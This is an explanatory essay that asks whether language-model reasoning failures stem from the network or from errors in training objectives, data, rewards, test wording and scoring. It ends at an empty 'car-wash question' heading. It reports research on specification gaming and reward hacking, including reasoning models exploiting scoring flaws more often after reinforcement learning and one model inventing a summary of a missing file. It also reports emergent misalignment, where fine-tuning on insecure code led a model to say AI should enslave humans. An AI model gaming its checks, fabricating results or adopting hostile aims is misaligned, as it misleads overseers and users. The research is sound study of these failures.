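# Can Reasoning Failures in Language Models Be Separated from Errors in How They Were Specified?

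## How language models are trained and where a specification can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to generate more. These models now solve hard problems in mathematics and programming but still get some simple logic tasks wrong. A logic task is a problem whose answer follows from stated premises or rules, such as a syllogism, an ordering puzzle or the induction of a rule from examples. For example, if all birds have lungs and robins have lungs, it does not follow that robins are birds, since dogs have lungs too, although the conclusion happens to be true. A model that says the conclusion follows has produced a reasoning failure, which is an answer that does not follow from the information given,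 on a task where a correct conclusion was available.

A language model's wrong answer can be explained in two broad ways. The failure may emerge from the network without anyone having specified it, in which case the model did not do what its developers trained it to do. Or it may follow from what developers trained, rewarded or asked the model to do, in which case the model succeeded at the wrong thing. A better learner should help with a failure to learn, but if the training itself favours the wrong answer, a better learner will give that answer more reliably. Choosing a repair therefore requires knowing what training favours, which changes from stage to stage.

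### The stages of training

Developers begin with pre-training. They collect a very large body of text (web pages for the most part, with textbooks, academic papers, computer code and some machine-written material) and adjust the network so that it gives high probability to each token in that text, given the tokens before it. In symbols, for a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ they raise the sum

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

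This sum is the training objective for this stage, the quantity that training increases. The resulting network is a base model. On average, the sum is highest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If text of this kind continues the question about robins with "yes" seven times in ten, a model scores best by giving "yes" a probability of 70%, whether or not "yes" is right.

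Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model optimises for what they call linguistic plausibility, meaning the statistically likeliest continuation, while people judge reasoning by correctness or validity. They conclude that any ability of a base model to reason well is incidental to its objective. "Incidental" may be too strong, because a good deal of text does follow a question with its right answer, and the objective favours the right answer in those cases. But it also favours a wrong answer when that is the likeliest continuation.

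Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it trains a base model to follow instructions and answer correctly. Commercial developers publish little about it. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top 50 models on a widely watched chatbot ranking in November 2024 had public post-training data. Tülu 3 is a convenient example because its developers released all their data, code and the full recipe, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

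Its first training step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still next-token prediction, but Chan and colleagues describe three changes. Each example pairs an instruction with a target response. Special markers, which are unlikely to appear in the pre-training text, show where the instruction ends and the response begins. Only the response's tokens count towards the score. This stage therefore rewards reproducing the target response. The developers expect that response to carry out the instruction successfully every time, so for the first time the likely continuation should also be the correct answer. Whether it is depends on who wrote the responses. For about 220,000 of the mathematics problems in Tülu 3, another language model, GPT-4o, wrote both the problem and the worked solution. Any uncaught mistake in those solutions would have become part of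 the target the model was trained to reproduce.

Preference tuning comes next. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training widens the gap

log p(preferred | prompt) − log p(rejected | prompt).

The preferences come from people, or from other language models used in their place, and are based on criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. This stage rewards whichever answer the judge preferred. A judge who checks the logic will prefer the valid answer about robins, but one who is in a hurry and knows that robins are birds may not.

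The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by Lambert and colleagues. The model writes its own answer instead of copying a target response, and a program called a verifier checks it. The answer receives a fixed reward if it passes and none if it fails, and training makes rewarded answers more probable. This works only for tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or an instruction like "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". This is the first stage whose objective includes correctness, but only as defined by the verifier's test. If the verifier checks only the final result, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

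The published scores give some idea of how closely the gains from RLVR match what it rewards. In the smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, the RLVR stage raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, and on the harder MATH set from 42.0 to 43.7. The verifier's training problems included material for both. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks that were not used for rewards, the score rose from 68.7 to 69.0. These are small differences from single runs, so they only suggest a pattern.

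RLVR has since become a standard part of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) lists DeepSeek R1, Magistral 1.2, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3-32B-Think among the models whose developers used it. The order of the stages also varies. DeepSeek has applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction tuning it first.

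### Five places where a specification error can enter

None of these stages optimises the intended task, meaning what people want the model to do. For a logic task, that is to give the conclusion that follows from the premises. A specification error is a mismatch between the intended task and whatever stands in for it, and it can enter in five places.

1. The training objective. Next-word prediction stands in for answering sensibly. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, call it a "powerful, though far from perfect, proxy".

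2. The training text. One might hope to remove the problem by choosing only good text. Chan and colleagues reply that good textbooks contain wrong reasoning on purpose. A textbook may print a question, then an incorrect answer, then an explanation of the mistake, and a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer has matched that pattern faithfully. In an open pre-training corpus they found a passage on a "common mistake in applying the demand and supply framework" and another that walks through an erroneous solution to a problem in Bayesian inference. Two passages establish that such text exists in good corpora. They don't establish how much of it there is, or whether it moves a model's answers.

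3. The reward or the verifier. In preference tuning the judge can be wrong, and in RLVR the program can pass answers it ought to reject, or reject answers it ought to pass. Robotics supplies a vivid case of a misled judge, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, retell: people rated a simulated hand on grasping an object, and training produced a hand that hovered between the camera and the object, so that it looked like a grasp.

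4. The wording of the question. A user or a tester can leave out a premise, write an ambiguous sentence or give two instructions that conflict. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to work through a folder of small tasks, and the file for one of them was empty. What the testers wanted was an omission or a report of the problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7, in a run they reproduce, made up a summary of an article that wasn't there.

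5. The scoring of the answer. The same researchers built a programming test in which one of the checks expects an incorrect output. A correct program fails that check. A tester who did not know about the fault would write down an error where the model had made none.

Only the objective, the text and the reward affect the network's weights during training. A badly worded test question or a faulty scoring key enters later, when the weights are fixed, so a model can be marked as failing even if its training had no faults. The same checking program can be used at either stage, as a verifier if its verdicts are used to update the weights or as a scoring key if they are only recorded.

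Training still affects how a model handles a bad question or a loose scoring rule. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair consisting of one model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where unintended behaviour could earn a high score. In all four pairs, the later model exploited the scoring more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

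The same error can be blamed on the objective, for training the model to copy the text, or on the text, for being a poor thing to copy. If every question in the pre-training text came with its correct answer, next-word prediction would favour correct answers, and nobody would complain about the objective. Instruction tuning repairs this mismatch by keeping the objective and replacing the text, while RLVR repairs it by replacing the objective. I doubt it matters much whether the objective or the text is called the error.

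### Ideal, design and revealed specification

In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, which helps to distinguish the mismatch from other problems. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, adopted the same three headings and described specification as defining the system's purpose. Specification has three levels, which Rudner and Toner explain with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot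 does in use.

For the question about robins, the ideal specification is to answer "yes" if and only if the premises entail the conclusion. The design specification is the combination of objective, text and rewards from the stages above, and the revealed specification is the "yes" on the screen. A failure can arise from a gap between the ideal and design specifications, which is a specification error in training, or from a gap between the design and revealed specifications, which covers anything that keeps a system from doing what its training favours. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still fail in ways unrelated to specification.

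Their example of Amazon's résumé-screening tool is closer to language models than the mug example is. Engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it learned to rate similar applicants highly and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool learned well, but the designers had specified candidates who resembled past hires when they wanted strong ones. A base model that has learned common human fallacies from its training text would be in the same position.

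An outside observer sees only the revealed level. The ideal level is easy to state for a logic task, which is one reason to study such tasks, but the design level of most leading models is a trade secret. Much of the disagreement over particular failures comes from different guesses about the design level.

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system exploits the gap between the ideal and design specifications. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their best-known example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified task rather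 than the learning algorithm, which had found an effective way to earn the reward.

They add that a slight misspecification may do no harm with a weak learner, which never finds the odd solution and ends up near the intended one. A stronger learner finds the odd solution, so better learning can turn a harmless specification error into a visible failure, contrary to the usual expectation that simple mistakes fade as models improve.

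Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues adapt the definition of specification gaming to language models: an action counts if it scores highly on the evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. They distinguish gaming during training, which many people call reward hacking, from gaming in deployment, where a finished model exploits a flaw in the task it is given.

### A correct specification and a wrong goal

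Competent but unwanted behaviour does not always come from a faulty specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes cases in which the specification is correct and the system performs well in training, but after training it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest example for this section. It describes a test in which Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, had to ask the user for the values of the unknowns in expressions such as x + y − 3 and then evaluate them. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, and the test expressions had none, one or three. Gopher asked for the right values when there were one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?".

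Nothing in the ten examples was wrong. They fit the rule "ask for each unknown, then answer", and they fit equally well the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". The two rules differ only on expressions without unknowns, and there were no such expressions among the examples. (The learning here took place in the prompt, without any change to the network's weights. Shah and colleagues regard it as an instance all the same, since any learning system can extend its examples in the wrong direction.)

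Whether such a specification counts as correct depends on how broadly the term is used. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that standard, ten examples with two unknowns each are a poor specification, and this case is a specification error. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses a narrower sense, in which a specification is correct if it never rewards the wrong behaviour. Both usages are reasonable, but the narrow one is more useful here. Almost any wrong generalisation could have been prevented by some further training example, so under the broad sense almost any failure is a specification error, and asking whether a failure came from the specification tells us little.

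The two problems can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from that goal.

### Three possibilities for any failure

What the Gopher example has in common with many others is that the training material left the answer open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this condition a precise form. Let f be a predictor, a function from inputs X to outputs Y, and let P be the distribution from which the developers draw their training examples. The risk of f is its average loss on that distribution,

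R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is. Training searches for an f with low risk. Underspecification is the case in which many different predictors have about the same, near-lowest risk and yet behave differently on inputs from outside P. Training has no grounds for choosing among them, so incidental matters such as the random numbers at the start can settle which one comes out.

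D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training distribution is bound to have the defect. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so a predictor that ignored it would have scored worse. Identically trained models should share a structural failure but differ in failures that come from underspecification.

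We can extend this contrast to any reasoning failure by asking how a perfect learner, a system that reaches the best possible score on the training objective, would answer the question that the real model got wrong. There are three possibilities.

1. Every perfect learner would fail. The objective favours the wrong answer, as when the training text mostly continues the question about robins with "yes".

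2. Some perfect learners would fail and others would not. Suppose that in all the training examples the valid conclusions were true and the invalid ones false. A system that checks validity and a system that checks truth then score the same, and they part company only over the robins.

3. Every perfect learner would succeed, but this network did not become one. The training examples settle the matter in favour of "no", and the network still could not compute or learn it.

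This is a working aid for this question, not an established taxonomy. The first two possibilities are close to the distinction D'Amour and colleagues draw, and the last adds the case where the fault is in the learner.

Whether an error counts as a reasoning failure or a specification error depends on which training objective is meant. A model trained in four stages has had several objectives, and next-word prediction may favour a "yes" that the verifier in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would have penalised. The classification also depends on whether a "perfect" model must reach the exact optimum or only come close. For next-word prediction, the exact optimum fixes the model's probabilities in every context that occurs in the training distribution, and leaves them undetermined only in contexts outside it. Real models come near the optimum at best, and models near it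 can still behave very differently. Logic problems make up a small part of the training text, so two models can have almost the same average loss but handle syllogisms quite differently. Under RLVR, even exactly optimal models can differ in how they reason, because every answer that passes the verifier earns the same reward, whatever reasoning led to it.

Finding one cause does not rule out another. The training text may make "yes" the most likely continuation, and the network may also be unable to tell a valid conclusion from a true one. In that case, the model would still answer "yes" after a developer corrected the text.

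## What it means to call a reasoning failure emergent

If a model answers "yes" about the robins because its training text favours "yes", an observer who has never seen that text may well call the failure emergent. Another may use the word because the network cannot distinguish validity from truth. Writers on language models use "emergent" in three main ways: for what appears at a certain scale and could not be predicted from smaller models, for what the designers neither intended nor foresaw, and for what belongs to a whole system and cannot be explained in terms of its parts. Nearly all of this literature is about abilities, so the definitions need some adjustment to fit failures.

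### Failures that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. "Larger" means having more parameters or using more training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

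Applied to failures instead of abilities, the definition makes a failure emergent if larger models show it and smaller ones do not. That excludes most reasoning failures. For example, a small model that cannot follow the question about robins also gets it wrong, so a larger model that gets it wrong still lacks an ability and does not show a new failure.

A model's failure at a task is also poor evidence of why it failed. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when it saw one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-word objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of a different design. Two years later, Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters with the same general design and no major change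 of architecture, so anyone who had blamed the objective in 2020 would have had to withdraw that diagnosis.

Some failures appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes points at which performance collapses as quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, becomes more aggressive, with larger models tolerating more compression because they have more redundancy. Quantisation does not change the training objective, text or rewards, so a specification error in training cannot explain the collapse.

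### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, deny that a jump in the scores requires any abrupt change in the models. Their argument starts from the observation that the loss on next-word prediction falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they let it fall as a power of the number of parameters N, which gives the probability of getting one token right as

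p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0.

This probability rises smoothly with N. But if the task needs k tokens and the tester gives credit only when all of them are right, then, with independent errors,

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^k.

The same formula holds for a chain of k reasoning steps, each of which is right with probability p.

| Chance that one step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
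|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The error per step falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next, but accuracy on a 500-step task stays near zero for two rows and then jumps to 61%. Within a row, accuracy falls as the task gets longer. At p = 0.99, it halves about every 69 steps, so a tester who tries only 10-step and 500-step problems will see the model succeed on most of the short ones and fail on almost all of the long ones, even though every step was equally reliable.

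Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they scored the models by accuracy, the ability to do the longer sums seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need correcting, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the researchers found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent. They also produced seemingly emergent abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a sharp enough metric.

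Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answer while their accuracy stayed near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete because it does not account for why the quality of intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance, and because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where no long string has to match. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on classification tasks to the scoring. A multiple-choice score is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a small change in probability can flip it.

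*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives a stronger reply. It tests models at points throughout their training, using two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and plots their scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer) all begin to improve once the loss drops below a threshold. The last two metrics are continuous, so the choice of metric cannot have created the threshold. However, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Both results may be right, since they come from different models and tests and plot performance against different quantities.

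*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection and therefore uses continuous measures. It still reports discontinuities, though only in small networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The choice of metric explains the arithmetic jumps well and probably explains many others, but it does not account for every threshold.

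The objection has limited force for failures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues object to inferring unpredictability from all-or-nothing metrics, not to the metrics themselves. A 500-step proof needs every step to be correct, so a success rate of 0.7% is a real failure. The arithmetic shows that a 1% error rate at each step is enough to produce it, without a special cause that sets in at step 100 or step 300. We still need to explain why 1% of steps go wrong, and the formula doesn't show whether the objective or the network is responsible.

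### Where the independence assumption fails

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that token errors are not independent. Strictly, the chance that a whole chain is right is

P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × … × P(step k right | all earlier steps right),

and this equals p^k if every factor equals p. The factors can differ from p in either direction.

Errors may cluster by problem, which can make accuracy higher than p^k. Suppose a model uses the right method on 99% of problems and gets every step right, but uses a wrong method on the other 1% and gets every step wrong. Its average step accuracy is 99%, the same as that of the model in the second row of the table, but it solves 99% of 500-step problems instead of 0.7%. Accuracy can also be higher than p^k if a model corrects a wrong step and goes on to reach the right answer. But later steps may be harder than earlier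 ones because they draw on more earlier results, in which case accuracy falls faster than p^k.

These departures make the formula a useful baseline. If a tester measures p on short problems and accuracy on long ones drops about as fast as p^k, compounding step errors are enough to explain the collapse. A faster drop means that the model makes more errors per step as problems get longer. This comparison is needed to evaluate claims that reasoning models collapse on long puzzles.

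### When larger models do worse

The best candidates for failures that emerge with scale come from inverse scaling, in which performance on a task worsens as loss on the training objective improves. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for examples, which drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest class. They tested the entries on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, and withheld some of these models from contestants so that nobody could tune a task to the quirks of one model family. Paid annotators agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task, so faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain the worsening performance.

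One of the winners is a pure logic task. Its 1,236 questions all use modus tollens, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". A typical question gives the premises "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", then asks whether the conclusion "John doesn't have a pet" is correct, which it is. In most model families, the smaller models scored near 100% and the larger ones near 0%.

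This looks like a reasoning failure that emerged as models grew, but the small models' high scores are weak evidence that they reasoned correctly. The correct answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a model that slightly favours "Yes" gets them all right without reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to this imbalance. The metric objection also applies here, because if the probability of "Yes" fell from 55% to 45% as models grew, the score would fall from 100% to 0%. The larger models did come to give the wrong answer, but the change in probability may have been gradual.

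McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the larger models learned to imitate human mistakes, since people also misapply modus tollens and the training text includes such errors. For other winning tasks, they propose that an easier task competes with the intended one. NeQA, for example, inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The smallest models score near chance. Larger ones associate beagles with dogs but miss the negation, and fall below chance at around 10²² FLOPs. On this account, the failure appears because models learn the association before they learn to handle negation.

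That account predicts that performance will recover once models acquire the other half, and on several tasks it does. On modus tollens, the two largest PaLM models did better than the next largest, and GPT-4 was almost perfect. This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on the training objective, because if next-word prediction favoured the wrong answer throughout, models with lower loss should keep doing worse. GPT-4's result is weaker evidence than the improvement within the PaLM family, since GPT-4 may have been trained on quite different text. However, even the largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) also reports that performance on four tasks kept getting worse under the standard test, and that on many of the tasks where it recovered, the best model was still close to chance.

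### When longer reasoning does worse

Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they answer, and a longer one usually improves the answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In one setup, they asked the model for a given amount of reasoning, from none up to a budget of thousands of tokens. In the other, they set no length, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the answer with the shortest reasoning to the one with the longest.

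The simplest task Gema and colleagues used states that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or program code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 scored almost 100% when it reasoned briefly and 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With five such distractors, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, but it had trouble with questions that resemble a famous paradox. One of these mentions "a room of n people" and the odds that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant material to these questions raised o3's accuracy, apparently because it made the paradox harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded recognising known problems over reasoning correctly.

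Gema and colleagues also used 200 zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives where and owns what. The largest grids need about 6,400 tokens if the solver makes no detours, and the models had 16,000 for reasoning, so they had enough room. When the models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate for all three models discussed in detail. With a set budget, the pattern was much less regular. A model that chooses its own length may write more because it made an early mistake, in which case the error causes the length. The counting results are firmer because Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both setups.

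Longer reasoning did little harm on the tasks from the earlier contest and none on standard arithmetic tests. Getting worse with size and getting worse with length therefore seem to be different failures. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about sound recordings, hints at the cause in one domain. Without special training, its model's accuracy collapsed as the reasoning grew longer, and after standard reinforcement learning it fluctuated without clear benefit. After training that also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. If changing the reward removes a failure, the network was able to do better, but its earlier training had not required it to.

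### Failures that nobody intended or foresaw

In the literature on abilities, "emergent" often just means that nobody trained the model for the ability. By the corresponding definition, a failure is emergent if it was neither intended nor expected. Almost all failures meet the first condition, since developers seldom intend them. Whether a failure was expected depends on who is judging and when. Someone who has read the training text may expect a mistake that surprises the model's developers.

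Emergent misalignment is the most thoroughly studied case. It is a failure of conduct more than of logic, but its cause is unusually easy to trace. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Betley, Tan and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery" in the slides for their original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, so it was unforeseen. It also fits the scale definition, since weaker models hardly showed the effect and the newer GPT-4.1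 showed it in about half of its answers.

The cause was nevertheless in the training text. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, say for a class on security. A developer who wanted a trustworthy programming assistant but did not notice that the example answers were full of security flaws would have made a specification error in the training text, and the resulting failure would be emergent in the sense of unforeseen.

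None of the 6,000 examples rewards a remark about enslaving humans. The examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "behave like an assistant who means harm", much as Gopher's ten examples fitted two rules about asking questions. The flaw in the training text explains why something went wrong, but it went wrong so broadly because of how the network generalises. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so the flaw can spread without post-training for good behaviour.

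In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training and used it to predict, to some extent, how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The failure had the same cause before anyone could predict it. Calling it "unforeseen" describes what people knew at the time, so we can't infer anything about its cause from that label.

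### Wholes and parts

The oldest of the three ideas comes from physics. Later papers trace it to Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972) but interpret the essay differently. Wei and colleagues take it to mean that quantitative changes can bring qualitative ones, while Schaeffer and colleagues read it as a claim about new properties that no one could predict even with exact knowledge of the details. When Stanford's AI institute, HAI, asked Schaeffer about the metric result, he said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But his experiments concern the shape of a curve, which doesn't settle that question, because a property of the whole can develop smoothly and a jump can occur without any such property.

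Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their arrangement but is surprising or hard to derive from them, while a strongly emergent one does not follow from them even in principle. A language model's answers are never strongly emergent. Anyone with the weights and the prompt can compute the probability of every token by arithmetic, so only weak emergence is worth discussing here.

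Krakauer and colleagues give emergence a testable definition. A system has emergent properties if a few coarse variables are enough to predict its behaviour, so that the microscopic details no longer matter. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. Emergent properties need not be surprising or appear abruptly. For a language model, the test is whether researchers can find compact internal variables that the model uses to produce its behaviour, which they cannot determine from the behaviour alone. The closest example is a network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal picture of the board. Even there, Krakauer and colleagues note that the evidence that the network uses this picture to choose its moves is weak.

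By this standard, the failure on the robins would be emergent if researchers found a quantity inside the network that tracked whether a conclusion is true, and showed that the model's "yes" depended on that quantity regardless of the premises. Emergent misalignment may come closer to meeting the standard. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one group produced it with a single rank-one adapter, which is about the simplest change that training can make to a weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow training shifted the network's activity in fairly similar directions on the training prompts and the evaluation questions. Both results suggest that a few variables could describe emergent misalignment, but neither shows that a few are enough.

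### Which senses compete with specification error

A failure that emerges with scale can have any cause, because emergence in this sense describes only when the failure appears. The compression collapse has nothing to do with the specification, while the errors on modus tollens may come from faithful imitation of human text. An unforeseen failure can also result from a specification error, and often will, because a developer who had foreseen the result would usually have corrected the specification.

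Only in the whole-and-parts sense can calling a property emergent conflict with calling it programmed. Krakauer and colleagues write that if extensive training has "programmed" a property into a network, they would hardly call it emergent. Their contrasting example is quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure although no one designed or selected it to do so. By this standard, a fallacy that the model copied from thousands of passages is programmed, while one that the text never contained, and that arises from the way the network compresses that text, is more like the voltage in quartz.

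An internal mechanism and a specification error can both help explain the same failure. Training text may favour a rule of judging conclusions by their truth, and the network may implement that rule with one compact variable. The variable explains how the network reaches the wrong answer, and the text explains why training produced the variable. The two explanations compete only if the mechanism would also have formed under a correct specification. In that case, the failure is a limit of the network, and "emergent" is a poor name for it because the word covers so much else. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses a better term, "fundamental", for failures intrinsic to the architecture, but it traces some of these failures to both next-word prediction and the way the network distributes its attention. Because repairing an objective is different from repairing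 an architecture, a developer can't use a label that covers both to decide which to repair.

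## Failures that come from the question or the scoring

Specification errors can enter in five places. Two of these, the wording of the question and the scoring of the answer, are outside the model, so researchers have to rule out errors in the test before attributing a failure to the objective or the architecture.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say on a given occasion. Someone who is tired may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to examine a common argument about language models. According to the argument, a model with some general ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails at one, we should be less confident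 that it has the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this as an inference to the best explanation, so it holds only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good.

Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this more to a limit of perception than to a limit of thought. They also cite three reasons, from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, why a model may perform below its competence: the test requires something besides the ability in question, the model lacks the computing resources to show that ability, or another process inside the network interferes.

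The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that testers should put a person and a machine under similar constraints before concluding that they differ in ability.

People can also abuse this distinction, since it is always possible to suppose that a model has an ability and that something hid it. Anyone who claims this needs to show that the same model can do the task under some condition where the tester hasn't given away the answer.

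### Four explanations from human psychology

Psychologists have had this argument about people since the 1960s. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. Roughly one person in ten gets this right, and many choose D and 3. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show drinks and ages, most people choose correctly, even though the logic is the same.

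In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West sorted explanations of apparent irrationality in people into four kinds. Each has a counterpart in language models.

| Explanation | In the selection task | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance error | A lapse of attention | An unlucky token in one run |
| Computational limit | Too many possibilities to hold in mind | A network limit |
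| Wrong norm | The experimenter marks by strict logic where another standard, such as which card is most informative, may be more sensible | A scoring key that rejects a good answer |
| Different reading of the task | The participant takes "if" to mean "if and only if", so turning the 3 makes sense | A question that omits a premise or allows two readings |

Stanovich and West tested these explanations by looking at differences between people. Random lapses should not carry over from one task to another, but people who erred on one reasoning task tended to err on others, so lapses could not explain all the errors. People with higher scores on ability tests also chose the logical answer to the card problem more often, which counts against the view that the experimenters were judging answers by the wrong norm.

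A language model can also err because its training objective favours the wrong answer, a cause that is not in the table. Such a model would repeatedly answer a clear question wrongly, even though the answer key is correct. To identify such a case, a tester has to rule out lapses, incorrect answer keys and rival readings of the question. The car-wash question shows how much work this takes.

### The car-wash question

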